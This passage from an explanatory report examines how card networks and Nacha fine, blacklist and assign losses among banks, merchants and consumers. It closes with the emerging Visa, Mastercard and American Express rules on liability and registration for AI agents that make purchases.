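Even when users complain, the networks' ratios may not identify the agent. Suppose an agent provider makes a million purchases a month at 50,000 shops and gets 2% of the purchases wrong. If every affected user files a dispute, there are 20,000 disputes, but the average shop receives fewer than one. No shop comes near a threshold, and the networks don't calculate a ratio for the provider, although its 2% would be above Visa's limit for a merchant. To find that provider, the networks would need each payment message to identify the agent, and would have to count disputes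 by agent as well as by shop.

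## Fines, blacklists and expulsion

A network usually punishes violations by fining the acquirer or originating bank responsible for the business. It can also impose suspension or expulsion in serious cases.

### The price lists

Under section 1.12.2 of the 2024 edition of Visa's rules, a member that breaks a core rule pays a $1,000 case fee and must submit a plan to fix the problem. If it misses the deadline, it also pays monthly charges that keep rising, which bring the total to $251,000 when it is 90 days late and $701,000 when it is 180 days late. Visa can also treat a violation as "significant" and charge up to $1 million a month, even if the member didn't know about it.

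Under Mastercard's general schedule, the fine depends on how many times a member has broken a rule in the past 12 months. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) describes a separate programme for illegal and brand-damaging sales. The usual charge is $200,000 for each offending merchant. If the acquirer can prove that the sales began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice, it may pay $2,500 a day instead. For an illegal pharmacy that had used a florist's account for 30 days, that would be $75,000. Mastercard may charge less if the acquirer stops the sales within two business days.

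These cases can start with a tip from the police, a trademark owner or an industry group, as well as from a cardholder. The programme can therefore catch a pharmacy whose customers are satisfied and never dispute a payment.

Nacha's fines come in three classes. *Nacha Fines Explained* (Cone, 2026) describes Class 1 as a repeat of an earlier violation within a year. Class 2 covers serious violations, such as ignoring a notice from Nacha or failing to reduce a business's rate of unauthorized returns. A Class 2 violation becomes Class 3 if it is egregious or lasts three months.

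| Violation | First charge | If it continues or recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Visa, core rules | $1,000, then $25,000 after a missed deadline | Another $50,000 after 30 days, with each later monthly charge $25,000 higher |
| Visa, other rules | $1,000, then $5,000 after a missed deadline | Monthly charges that reach $50,000 after 150 days and keep rising |
| Visa, significant violations | $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million a month |
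| Mastercard, payment system integrity | Up to $25,000 | Up to $100,000 each from the fourth violation in 12 months |
| Mastercard, illegal or brand-damaging sales | $200,000 per merchant, or $2,500 a day if recent | Suspension or termination of the member is possible |
| Nacha, Class 1 | Up to $1,000 | Up to $5,000 for the third recurrence |
| Nacha, Class 2 | Up to $100,000 a month | Class 3 after three months |
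| Nacha, Class 3 | Up to $500,000 a month | Suspension of the business from sending payments |

In Class 3 cases, Nacha's enforcement panel can order the bank to suspend the business responsible. According to Northern Trust's *ACH Rules Violation*, Nacha announces the suspension to all participating banks, and only the panel can lift it.

Nacha's actual fines are far below these limits. Its *2025 ACH Rules Compliance Snapshot* (2026) lists 700 reported violations and 242 fines totaling $750,750, or about $3,100 each. The total is tiny compared with the value of ACH payments, though it rose from $186,250 in 2023 (*2023 ACH Rules Compliance Snapshot*, 2024) and $361,250 in 2024 (*2024 ACH Rules Compliance Snapshot*, 2025). Small institutions received 174 of the 242 fines in 2025, although large banks send most of the payments.

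Nacha's explanation for the low totals is that a first violation usually brings only a warning letter, and that its involvement is generally enough to make a bank fix the problem (Nacha, 2020). That is plausible for clerical errors, which a bank has no reason to repeat, but less reassuring for deliberate abuse. The totals don't separate the two. Visa and Mastercard publish no comparable totals, so outsiders can't tell how often they charge the amounts on their lists.

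### From the network to the shop

Visa's rules make the member responsible for paying an assessment, whether it absorbs the cost, passes it on, or bills its customer for more than Visa charged. The member must not tell the customer that Visa has fined the customer. A shop that is billed therefore owes the money to its acquirer under the merchant agreement, and the acquirer can usually deduct it from the shop's card takings.

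Suppose Mastercard charges an acquirer $200,000 for the florist's misconduct. The acquirer holds $30,000 of the florist's money and takes all of it. It can sue the florist for the other $170,000, but bears the loss if the florist has nothing left. Merchants therefore pay for their own misconduct unless they are broke or have disappeared, in which case the acquirer pays.

In the Payments Experts Podcast episode *Why Merchants Get MATCH'd After Fraud They Didn't Cause*, lawyers for merchants complain that a merchant can have a six-figure fine debited from its account before it can respond, and that nobody will show it the network's letter. These lawyers sell their services to such merchants, so they have a reason to stress the worst cases. But Visa's rules are consistent with their complaint, because they give notice of a violation and the right to appeal only to the member bank.

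### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of fines in 1968. Someone who weighs costs against benefits will break a rule if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. To deter that person, the fine has to satisfy:

Fine ≥ gain ÷ chance of detection

Suppose an agent provider can save $40,000 by skipping safety tests, with a 10% chance that anyone finds out. A $40,000 fine would cost it only $4,000 on average, so it would skip the tests. The fine has to be at least $400,000 to remove the incentive. If the provider also had to hand over the $40,000 it saved, a $360,000 fine would be enough.

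At the same 10% chance of detection, Mastercard's $200,000 charge would deter only gains of up to $20,000. An illegal pharmacy can make much more than that, but its acquirer gains far less than the pharmacy does. An acquirer that keeps 50 cents of every $100 earns $5,000 from a pharmacy with $1 million in sales, so the charge would deter it once the chance of detection passes 2.5%. This is a good argument for fining sponsors, who have less to gain from a client's misconduct than the client does.

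The argument weakens when the acquirer can pass the fine on to the merchant. An acquirer that expects to recover the whole $200,000 from a rich merchant risks little by keeping that merchant. It risks the most with merchants that have little money, which are also the ones a fine is least likely to deter directly.

Another gap is that Nacha normally issues a warning for a first violation, with no fine to deter it, however likely detection is. Nacha makes an exception for egregious violations, which are willful or reckless and involve at least 500 payments or $500,000. A gym that forged 400 members' signatures and collected $40 from each would fall below both limits. Its bank would have to repay the $16,000 but might get only a warning from Nacha.

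### Why expulsion works among diamond dealers

Expulsion can deter people who could never pay a large enough fine. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), by the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein, describes how this worked in New York's diamond trade. Dealers passed valuable stones to one another on credit, often without a written contract. They took disputes to their club's arbitrators, and a member who ignored an award could lose his membership. The club also told diamond exchanges abroad, so he could not simply start again in Antwerp.

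Bernstein found a similar system in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (2001). Cotton merchants and mills settled disputes by arbitration within their trade associations. The associations expelled firms that refused to pay awards, and circulated the firms' names. Courts would enforce the awards in both trades, but members seldom needed to go to court.

The threat of expulsion works when honest trade is worth more than a single theft. A dealer who earns $100,000 a year and expects to work for ten more years would lose about $1 million in future income, before discounting, by stealing a $300,000 parcel of stones. The owner of a fraudulent web shop who plans to abandon it in three months has almost no future income to lose, and if the owner can set up another company for $1,000, expulsion costs about that much.

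Diamond dealers also have a selfish reason to shun an expelled member, since he might steal from them next. Acquirers have less reason to shun a bad merchant, because they can charge it higher fees, keep a reserve against refunds, and profit while its customers lose money. A card network also cannot rely on gossip to identify cheats, because it has millions of merchants and most of them know nothing about one another.

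### The MATCH list

Card acquirers share information about merchants they have dropped through MATCH (now MATCH Pro), a database that Mastercard runs. Every Mastercard acquirer must search it before signing a merchant. An acquirer that ends its relationship with a merchant must add the merchant within five days if it has reason to believe any of eleven listed conditions applies. Most of the database's reason codes concern misconduct or poor security, including excessive chargebacks, fraud, transaction laundering, illegal sales and failure to meet the card-data security standard. There are also codes for insolvency and for identity theft, where the person named on the account may be a victim.

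An entry can include up to five of the merchant's owners, with their addresses and identification numbers. The search also finds names that sound alike, such as "Easy" and "EZ". An owner who closes one company and opens another may therefore still appear, unless he uses someone else's name. The system deletes entries after five years.

A listed merchant can ask the acquirer that dropped it to remove the listing, and the acquirer must answer within 30 days. Mastercard's rules allow removal on only two grounds: the acquirer says it made the entry in error, or a merchant listed for poor data security proves that it has fixed the problem. A merchant listed for any other reason depends on the acquirer to admit a mistake, even if the merchant has refunded every customer.

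The penalties also encourage acquirers to list merchants when in doubt. An acquirer that fails to list a merchant risks an assessment and a claim from the next acquirer that signs the merchant. An acquirer that wrongly lists a merchant can face an assessment for leaving false data uncorrected, but no other acquirer has a reason to bring a claim because none has lost money.

The Green Sheet (2025), a payments trade magazine, reports that removals are still rare. It describes four mistaken listings that lawyers reversed. In one, an acquirer dropped a merchant over a public controversy and listed it for "fraud", although there had been none. Another merchant was listed for excessive chargebacks when it was below Mastercard's threshold. These cases are the lawyers' own successes, so they show that serious errors happen but not how often.

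Mastercard's rules still allow acquirers to sign listed merchants, and some processors have done so on a large scale. In 2015 the payment processor CardFlex, later renamed Cliq, agreed to a court order in an FTC case. The order permanently barred the company from processing payments for clients placed on the MATCH list for reasons such as excessive chargebacks (U.S. District Court, 2026). In May 2026 the court found that Cliq had violated the order. According to the FTC (2026), the company had processed hundreds of millions of dollars for merchants on the list. The court ordered Cliq and two executives to pay $6.5 million rather than the amount the FTC had requested (Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer, *FTC Updates (May 18-29, 2026)*, 2026).

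Cliq's case is strong evidence that the list alone does not keep merchants out, since the company ignored even a court's ban. In a complaint, the FTC alleges that another processor, Nuvei, opened accounts for merchants that other processors or banks had terminated for cause. A blacklist works like expulsion from the diamond trade only if everyone who reads it has a reason to refuse the people on it. An agent rulebook would need to forbid sponsors from taking on expelled providers, or make doing so very expensive. That would still leave open whether an AI agent can be expelled at all.

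### Card-data breaches and three disputes

The best-known legal disputes over the networks' sanctions concern stolen card data. Businesses that handle card data must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which includes rules on encryption, passwords and who may see card numbers. A council founded by the card networks maintains the standard, and each network enforces it through its own contracts.

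Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026) requires a business to notify Visa within three days of a suspected breach. Visa can require the business to hire an investigator from an approved list, who reports directly to Visa. A member that misses a step can owe up to $100,000 per incident. For breaches at the smallest merchants, the charge starts at $5,000.

The larger bills usually come from compensation for issuers. Mastercard, for example, can charge the acquirer when a breach affects at least 50,000 Mastercard accounts. It multiplies the number of accounts at risk by a fixed amount and may subtract a deductible. Issuers then get part of the cost of replacing cards and watching accounts for fraud. Because a formula sets the bill, the merchant may owe more or less than the harm it caused.

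The shoe and hat retailer Genesco challenged such a bill. Hackers had captured card data as it crossed Genesco's network in 2010, and Visa charged two acquirers, Wells Fargo and Fifth Third, about $13.3 million. Only $10,000 of this was fines, and the rest was meant to compensate issuers. The banks recovered the money from Genesco, which sued Visa in 2013. Genesco argued that it had complied with PCI DSS, that Visa had broken its own rules, and that the charges were penalties unrelated to actual losses, which are unenforceable under California law. The judge refused to dismiss the case. It settled in 2016 before trial, and Genesco reported a gain of about $9 million from a litigation settlement over the breach.

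Cisero's, a family restaurant in Park City, Utah, had much less money to fight its charges. Visa and Mastercard suspected in 2008 that thieves had stolen card data from the restaurant, and the resulting charges came to about $90,000. U.S. Bank took roughly $10,000 from the restaurant's account, and its processor, Elavon, sued for most of the rest. The owners countersued in 2011, arguing that two forensic firms had found no proof of a theft, that the charges bore no relation to any loss, and that they had never had a fair chance to contest them. The investigators did find that the restaurant's software had stored card data it should not have kept. No court published a ruling on whether the charges were lawful.

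In *Paymentech v. Landry's*, Paymentech, an acquirer that is part of JPMorgan Chase, sued one of its merchants, a Houston restaurant and hotel group. Thieves had stolen card data from Landry's in 2014 and 2015, and Visa and Mastercard charged Paymentech about $20 million. Landry's refused to reimburse Paymentech, arguing that the charges were unlawful penalties. A federal appeals court ruled for Paymentech in 2023. Landry's had promised in its contract to cover such assessments, so it had to pay whether or not the networks could lawfully have imposed them on Paymentech. It also could not sue the networks in Paymentech's place, because it had not paid Paymentech.

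Genesco got further because it had already paid and could assert its acquirers' rights against Visa. So a merchant's best chance is to pay first and sue afterward, which is possible for a large retailer but not for most restaurants.

### Rule-maker, judge and payee

Critics object that a card network writes the rule, decides whether somebody broke it, and collects the money. The appeal procedures do little to address this. A member that appeals to Visa must produce new evidence within 30 days and pay $5,000, which Visa refunds if the member wins. Visa's decision is final. At Mastercard, a member can ask the Chief Franchise Officer to review an assessment. Mastercard may charge $500 for the review, and the officer may choose not to act. Merchants cannot appeal under either procedure, and an acquirer that can pass the fine on to the merchant has little reason to appeal on the merchant's behalf.

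The criticism about payment is weaker in breach cases, where most of the money is meant for issuers. In Genesco's case, Visa's fines were less than 0.1% of the total. But issuers are also the network's customers, and competing for their business gives the network a reason to be generous to them at a merchant's expense.

The networks argue that they have to act quickly, that they understand payment fraud better than a judge would, and that members agreed to the rules. The need for speed justifies stopping an illegal pharmacy's payments within days, but not denying a neutral review of a $13 million bill months later, when nothing is urgent. Expertise is a better argument, though independent arbitrators can have it too, as the diamond and cotton trades show. On consent, the court in *Landry's* held a large company to the contract it had signed, which settles what that company owes. But a small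 restaurant that needs to take cards had no real chance to negotiate the same terms.

Nacha's staff can only recommend fines, and a seven-member panel decides on them. Visa makes an exception for Chile, where its rules provide for an impartial third party to resolve members' disputes over assessments. Visa could offer the same review elsewhere without giving up its power to act first. An agent rulebook could go further and let agent providers appeal in their own name, since they will often be the ones who pay.

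## Who pays when a payment goes wrong

Most bad payments never lead to a fine, but somebody has to bear the loss. The networks' dispute and return rules determine who, within the limits of US consumer protection law.

### A disputed card purchase

Suppose the shopper orders the $100 shoes online with her Visa card and they never arrive. She complains to the issuer, which must check that her claim fits one of Visa's numbered conditions, known as reason codes. Hers is 13.1, for goods or services not received. Visa sorts the conditions into four groups: fraud, authorization, processing errors and consumer disputes. The issuer usually has 120 days to file a dispute, but Chargeflow notes that the limit can be 540 days for some late deliveries, such as pre-orders.

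The acquirer then takes $100 from the shop, which can accept the loss or contest it. The 2024 edition of Visa's rules gives the acquirer 30 days to answer, but the shop may have much less. *Visa chargebacks* (2026), a guide by the payment processor Adyen for its merchants, lists a deadline of 9 days in the United States and Canada and 18 elsewhere. The shop gets one chance to send evidence, such as a courier's proof of delivery. Once it does, it gets the $100 back for the time being.

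If the shopper still says she did not receive the shoes, the issuer has 30 days to pursue her claim, and the acquirer then has 30 days to accept or refuse it. If the acquirer refuses, the issuer has 10 days to ask Visa to arbitrate. The case can take 100 days to reach arbitration, and a bank that misses a deadline loses, with few exceptions.

The loser pays an arbitration fee, which Adyen puts at $500 and Chargeflow at $600. If the issuer would gain $100 by winning and owe a $500 fee by losing, it needs to be more than 83% sure of winning. Small disputes seldom justify that risk, so they usually end when one of the banks gives in.

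The shop is in a weaker position if the shopper says she never bought the shoes. Visa (2016) explained that its system decides fraud disputes automatically, and that merchants can respond only on certain grounds, such as having already refunded the customer or having "compelling evidence" that ties her to the purchase, like delivery to an address that matches the issuer's records. Given such evidence, the issuer must contact her and explain why she still disputes the payment, but the shop doesn't get its $100 back in the meantime.

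Merchants bear most of the losses from disputes. Banking Finance Law Daily (2016) summarizes a study of processors that handled more than a fifth of US signature-based card payments. Merchants received chargebacks on 1.6 of every 10,000 Visa and Mastercard sales, about half of them for fraud, and paid for 70 to 80% of the chargebacks. Some may have paid without being at fault, because contesting a small claim can cost more than the claim is worth. Contesting claims may soon become cheaper. In April 2026, Visa announced an AI tool that writes merchants' responses to disputes and another that summarizes merchants' documents for issuers.

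### A returned bank debit

ACH has a simpler procedure. Suppose the gym takes $40 from the account of someone who never joined. She signs a statement for her bank that she did not authorize the debit. The bank refunds her and has 60 days from settlement to send the debit back. For most other returns, including unauthorized debits to a business account, the customer's bank has only two banking days, so a business needs to check its account daily.

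The originating bank has to take the debit back, and it recovers the $40 from the gym. Even if the gym has a signed membership form, it cannot use the form to reverse the return and must pursue her outside ACH, for example in small claims court.

After the 60 days, the receiving bank can still claim on the originating bank's warranty that the account holder authorized the debit. Nacha allows such claims for two years on consumer accounts and one year on business accounts. The warranty holds if the authorization was genuine, so the signed form matters at this stage. If the receiving bank asks for a copy, the originating bank must supply it within ten banking days.

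This system is cheap to run because nobody has to weigh two versions of what happened, but it covers much less than card disputes do. If the gym's pool is closed all year, a member who agreed to the $40 debits can't have them returned as unauthorized, whereas a cardholder could dispute the charges because she didn't get the service she paid for.

### What US law guarantees consumers

A consumer has legal rights against her own bank, whatever the networks' rules say. Regulation Z, under the Truth in Lending Act, covers credit cards. Regulation E, under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards, ACH debits and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts.

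| Unauthorized payment | Most the consumer can lose under federal law |
|---|---|
| Credit card, after a thief steals the card | $50 |
| Credit card, when the thief has only the number | Nothing |
| Debit card, reported within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Debit card, reported later | $500 |
| ACH debit, reported within 60 days of the statement that shows it | Nothing |
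| Debit card or ACH, not reported within those 60 days | No limit on later payments that a report would have prevented |

In remarks at a Federal Reserve conference (*Commentary*, 2015), law professor Adam Levitin finds no good explanation for such differences other than history. The caps depend on how quickly the customer reports the problem. Both statutes ignore an account holder's earlier negligence, as Facciolo points out in the *Chicago-Kent Law Review*. A customer who writes her PIN on her debit card has the same protection as one who memorizes it.

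Under Regulation E, the bank has to prove that a disputed payment was authorized. It normally has ten business days to investigate, and if it needs longer it must return the money provisionally.

The two regulations define "unauthorized" differently. Under Regulation Z, a payment is unauthorized if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Regulation E has the same condition on benefit but requires only a lack of actual authority. However, if a customer gives someone her card and code, that person's payments count as authorized until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized. A mother who lends her son a debit card for $30 of groceries therefore has no claim under Regulation E when he spends $300 on a games console. This exception could also matter when a customer gives her payment details to an AI agent. Regulation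 E also does not protect a customer who is tricked into sending the money herself.

Regulation Z also covers some disputes over purchases that the cardholder did make. She can dispute a charge for undelivered goods within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. For defective goods, she can refuse to pay the issuer if she first tried to settle with the merchant. The purchase must usually have cost more than $50 and taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her home. Regulation E has no equivalent for debit cards. Visa's dispute rules cover both credit and debit cards and have no 100-mile limit, which makes them much more useful for online shopping.

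### What zero liability adds

Visa and Mastercard also promise cardholders "zero liability" for unauthorized payments. Suppose a woman notices that her debit card is missing, a thief spends $900 with it a week later, and she tells her bank the day after that. She could owe $500 under Regulation E but would normally owe nothing under the network's promise. Visa excludes some commercial and prepaid cards, and an issuer can refuse to pay if the cardholder was grossly negligent.

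The promise saves the holder of a stolen credit card at most $50, and when only the card number is stolen, it adds nothing to the protection the law already gives. It therefore mainly helps debit-card holders who report a theft late. Consumers bore 3% of debit-card fraud losses in 2015, issuers 58% and merchants 39%, according to Federal Reserve figures in Cooper and Zywicki (2017), *A Chip Off the Old Block or a New Direction*.

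Levitin sees a drawback in sparing consumers the cost of fraud. They have little reason to prefer a safer way to pay, and merchants want payments to be quick. A merchant that adopts a fast but insecure method may impose some of the fraud losses on banks and other merchants. But he thinks raising consumers' liability is politically impossible, and many issuers would not bother to collect small sums from them anyway.

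### The cheapest preventer

A common principle in law and economics is that a loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose a type of fraud costs $10 a year per card. The issuer could stop it for $3, the merchant for $8 and the cardholder for $30. If the issuer bears the loss, it will spend $3 to avoid losing $10. If the merchant bears it, it will spend $8, which is $5 more than necessary. If the cardholder bears it, she will do nothing and lose the $10.

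The economist Ronald Coase argued that if everyone could bargain at no cost, the initial liability rule would not affect who takes precautions. A merchant liable for a $10 fraud could pay the issuer $5 to prevent it, and both would gain if prevention cost the issuer less than $5. But millions of merchants can't each negotiate with thousands of issuers, so who takes precautions depends largely on the network's rule.

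Preventing fraud also has costs beyond equipment. Cooper and Zywicki cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that paying with a chip card took 13 seconds in 2016, against 6 for swiping one. Security systems also refuse some honest customers. On this view, a network should not aim for zero fraud but for the lowest value of:

Total cost = fraud losses + cost of precautions, including delays and wrongly refused payments

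Shops can reduce fraud, for instance by installing better terminals, and issuers and networks can reduce it with software that detects unusual spending. The total cost of fraud and precautions is lowest when an extra dollar spent by either side would prevent the same amount of fraud. Both sides should usually take precautions, but a rule that always makes one side pay for fraud can leave the other with no reason to do so.

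### The 2015 chip-card shift

The US move to chip cards tested this principle on a national scale. A thief who copies a magnetic stripe can make a working counterfeit because the stripe holds the same data for every payment, whereas a chip produces a new code each time. France adopted chips early, in 1992, but the United States still relied on stripes more than twenty years later. US losses from counterfeit cards rose from about $1.7 billion in 2011 to $2.4 billion in 2013.

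Until October 2015, US issuers generally bore the losses from counterfeit cards if the merchant had followed the network's security rules. The networks then introduced a liability shift, a rule that moves fraud losses to whichever side has not adopted a required safeguard. If a thief used a counterfeit of a chip card at a terminal that could not read chips, the merchant's side paid. The issuer still paid if it had not put a chip in the customer's card, or if both sides had upgraded. The networks delayed the shift until 2021 for fuel pumps, which were expensive to convert.

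Fortune (2015) reported that the whole changeover would cost an estimated $8.65 billion. The networks left each shop to decide whether a new terminal, at roughly $500 to $1,000, was worth the money. Suppose a terminal costs $750 and lasts five years, which works out to $150 a year. A sandwich shop that expects $40 a year in counterfeit fraud would keep its old terminal, while an electronics shop that expects $3,000 would upgrade. Cooper and Zywicki consider this better than a mandate, which would have made both shops upgrade.

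According to Visa (2019), the number of US merchant locations that accepted chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in June 2019, about 80% of storefronts. By March 2019, the value of counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87% at merchants that had upgraded to accept chip cards.

Counterfeit fraud also fell by 62% across all US merchants, so most of it did not simply move to shops with old terminals. The rate of all fraud with a card physically present fell less, by 40%. US issuers mostly didn't require a PIN with the chip, so a thief with a genuine stolen card could often still use it.

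Criminals could also turn to online shops, where a chip gives no protection. Federal Reserve estimates show that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose by more, from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Some of that rise would have happened anyway because online sales were growing. The pattern was similar in Britain after it adopted chips and PINs. Counterfeit losses fell from £129.7 million in 2004 to £43.4 million in 2013, but remote card fraud more than doubled between 2004 and 2008.

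Who paid also changed when fraud moved online. Issuers had borne most counterfeit losses before the shift, but merchants generally bear the loss when a thief uses a stolen card number online. A merchant could therefore buy a new terminal, stop counterfeit fraud in its shop, and lose more to fraud on its website.

### Authenticated online payments

The networks offer online merchants a similar liability shift through 3-D Secure, in which the issuer checks the customer's identity. Visa's version, Visa Secure, can protect a merchant that requests the check from certain fraud disputes even if the issuer doesn't take part, so an issuer can't avoid those losses by declining to participate. These shifts don't affect disputes over goods that never arrive.

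Merchants do not always want the protection, because an extra step at checkout drives some customers away. Suppose an online shop has $1 million in sales, a 25% profit margin and $3,000 in fraud losses. If the extra step reduces sales by 2%, the shop gives up $5,000 in profit to save $3,000.

Many merchants accepted the trade, according to the security engineer Ross Anderson (2012). He called the system perhaps the most successful authentication protocol ever, despite its poor technical design, and credited the incentives it gave merchants. He also reported that in many countries banks then passed the loss to cardholders by holding them responsible if somebody had used their password. US issuers have much less room to do this, because federal law caps cardholders' liability and does not treat the use of a stolen password as their authorization. A liability shift between businesses thus needs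 a legal limit that stops them from passing the loss on to consumers.

### Do networks choose the cheapest preventer?

Levitin (2011) argues in *Private Disordering* that card networks allocate losses according to bargaining power. Since merchants, issuers and cardholders can't all negotiate with one another, the most powerful party sets the rules. The loss then tends to fall on whoever is least likely to leave when costs rise, even if that party can do little about fraud.

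In the earlier example, the issuer could stop the fraud for $3 and the merchant for $8. A network that makes issuers pay might lose some of them to a rival network. Merchants have fewer alternatives, because they need to accept the cards their customers carry. The network therefore has a reason to make merchants pay, even though doing so wastes $5 per card. Levitin also points out that nearly identical card systems have different liability rules and security standards in different countries, so at least some of those rules and standards are probably inefficient.

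He proposes a system for coordinating security in which every affected group is adequately represented. He also wants stronger antitrust enforcement against network rules that restrict how merchants price card payments, so that people choosing how to pay can see the cost of fraud. In remarks in 2015, he conceded that private rule-makers are probably more expert and responsive than governments, and that politics distorts government decisions much as market power distorts private ones.

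Cooper and Zywicki give a good explanation of why Britain adopted chip cards before the United States. Telephone connections were expensive in Britain at the time, so many shops accepted cards without contacting the issuer, and a secure card was the best available substitute for that check. American shops could check each payment with the issuer cheaply and immediately, and the US fraud rate was about 5 cents per $100 of spending, compared with 14 pence per £100 in Britain. On this account, the United States was right to wait until counterfeit fraud grew.

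In *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* (2008), Richard Epstein and Thomas Brown argue that no single party is likely to be able to prevent card fraud at the lowest cost, and that somebody has to coordinate precautions along the whole chain. They think no outside public body is likely to know enough to do it better. Gillette and Walt, also legal scholars, expect businesses to adjust prices for the risks that payment rules assign them, at least where the parties are sophisticated or the market is active. For instance, a merchant that bears more of the fraud losses might demand a lower interchange fee.

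A small shop, however, has no such leverage. Cooper and Zywicki's model also assumes, as a first approximation, that the network acts like a planner who minimizes everyone's costs. Levitin disputes this assumption, so the model can show what an efficient network would do but not that Visa and Mastercard are efficient.

The chip evidence supports Cooper and Zywicki on the design of the rule, since merchants controlled the missing safeguard, the rule also penalized issuers that delayed, and counterfeit fraud fell sharply without a mandate. It supports Levitin on who benefited, since merchants paid for the terminals while much of the saving went to issuers, which had previously borne most counterfeit losses. Some merchants also took losses they could not prevent. Florida grocers who sued the networks in 2016 said they had bought chip terminals in time but had to wait for the payment companies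 to certify them, and paid for counterfeit fraud in the meantime.

Both accounts can be true, because a powerful network may choose an efficient rule when that rule also suits its most valuable customers. The results therefore show that a liability shift can change behavior quickly, but they do not show that a network will always assign the loss to the right party.

A rulebook for AI agents could make the agent provider pay for an agent's mistakes unless the provider had taken a specified precaution. That precaution would have to prevent the losses in question and be as easy to verify as a chip terminal. Levitin's argument also suggests that if a few large providers could leave the network and small merchants could not, the merchants might end up paying for the agents' mistakes.

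## The rules card networks have written for AI agents that buy things

Visa's rulebook now covers AI agents that make purchases and makes the cardholder responsible for what their agent does. Mastercard handles agents mainly through optional products, while American Express has promised to cover errors by agents registered with it. None of this fully settles who pays when an agent follows its instructions and still buys something useless.

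### What Visa requires

Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, as Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti note in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (2026). According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, an agent provider's main duties are to register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match the authority the user gave, and keep records of each transaction. FBT Gibbons adds that identity checks must follow Visa's technical specifications and that the agent must pay with a token, a substitute card number that Visa issues for the purpose. Because Visa writes the specifications, it can probably tighten the duties by revising them.

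Registration brings the agent provider into the chain of contracts. Visa's older rules make a member bank responsible for the outside firms it uses, but neither law firm explains whether an agent provider needs a similar sponsor. If it doesn't, the new system lacks the responsibility that gave acquirers a reason to be careful about whom they admitted.

A provider can avoid registration if its agent types an ordinary card number into a checkout page, but issuers can block such purchases. JPMorgan Chase now stops agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers have simply given them the card details, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). If other large issuers do the same, agents will need network credentials to pay by card, and their providers will have to register.

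The rule on liability favours the banks. Visa's rules make the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", as quoted by TinyFish, a company that builds web agents. Cardholders never signed Visa's rulebook, so the rules also require them to acknowledge this responsibility. The acknowledgment cannot remove their rights under federal law. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, for example, voids any agreement by a consumer to waive its protections.

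Visa requires order confirmations to be available for 120 days, TinyFish reports, but some disputes start much later. Suppose an agent buys a concert ticket in January for a show in August, and the organizer cancels the show without giving refunds. By the time the cardholder complains, the provider may have deleted the confirmation. Even a complete set of confirmations would show only what the agent bought, not what the user told the agent she wanted or why the agent made its choice.

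### Why agents did not fit the old rules

Card rules sort payments by who starts them. Either the cardholder takes part at the time, or the merchant charges her later with permission she gave earlier, as with a monthly subscription. A later charge must refer to an original payment that she approved.

Suppose a cardholder tells an agent to buy a certain camera once the price falls below $400. She may be asleep when the agent buys it, and she may never have used the shop before, in which case there is no earlier payment to refer to. FBT Gibbons found no category for such a payment in the networks' rules.

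Agents also have trouble with 3-D Secure identity checks. The issuer can often approve a human buyer without asking her to do anything, because it receives up to 150 pieces of data about her device and behaviour. An agent running in a data centre produces no typing or touchscreen data, so the issuer's system treats it as suspicious and sends a one-time code to the cardholder's phone. The sale fails because the agent cannot read the code.

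The industry has two workarounds, according to FBT Gibbons. A merchant can request authentication while the cardholder is absent if it can link the payment to an earlier approval, or it can use an exemption meant for corporate purchasing. Neither was designed for consumers who use software to shop for them, and some issuers accept these workarounds more readily than others.

### Optional programmes

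The networks have mostly announced products and technical standards for agents. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol with the internet company Cloudflare in October 2025, so that merchants could tell shopping agents from malicious bots. In March 2026, Visa (2026) started Agentic Ready, a programme in which European issuers test payments by agents. In June, Visa (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI and a directory of agents and merchants that Visa has verified. Controlling such a directory could give a network market power over agent providers.

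In 2025, Mastercard introduced Agent Pay, which includes Agentic Tokens, its version of a restricted card number for agents. In September 2026, it added a virtual card that lets an agent buy things online without asking before each purchase, according to *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026). Cardholders can cap spending, limit the agent to certain shops or require their approval for purchases.

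Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is a record of who authorized an agent and what the agent was allowed to buy. Mastercard told Sataua that the record could help resolve disputes and that cardholders would have the same protections as in other card purchases. But when Sataua asked who would be responsible if an agent bought something outside its instructions, the company pointed to the record and did not name anyone. Mastercard's public transaction rules also leave agents out, and its May 2026 chargeback guide has no reason code for them, according to TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this*.

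American Express has gone furthest for cardholders by promising to cover registered agents' errors. It can make that promise more easily than Visa because it issues most of its own cards as well as running the network. It can absorb a loss itself, whereas Visa would have to impose the cost on thousands of issuers, or on merchants or agent providers.

Other bodies are still at an early stage. EMVCo, which maintains the specifications for chip cards and 3-D Secure and is owned by six card networks, has a task force on agent payments, according to Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*. UnionPay, the Chinese card network, has its own protocol for these payments. Some in the industry also want "know your agent" checks, modelled on banks' identity checks for new customers.

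Nacha appears to rely on its ordinary rules for purchases by AI agents. A session at its April 2026 conference, *Agentic Commerce Is Here*, covered whether such purchases would lead to disputes, and its organizers expected that agents could increase returns and friendly fraud. Under the ordinary rules, the seller would initially bear the loss if the account holder signed a statement that she had not authorized the debit. A customer who had authorized the agent could not honestly sign that statement just because she disliked what it bought.

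| Measure | What it does | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's agent rules | Require registration, verified instructions, controls and records | Binding by contract |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Lets merchants recognize approved agents | Merchants choose whether to adopt it |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Gives agents restricted tokens | Product programme with its own terms |
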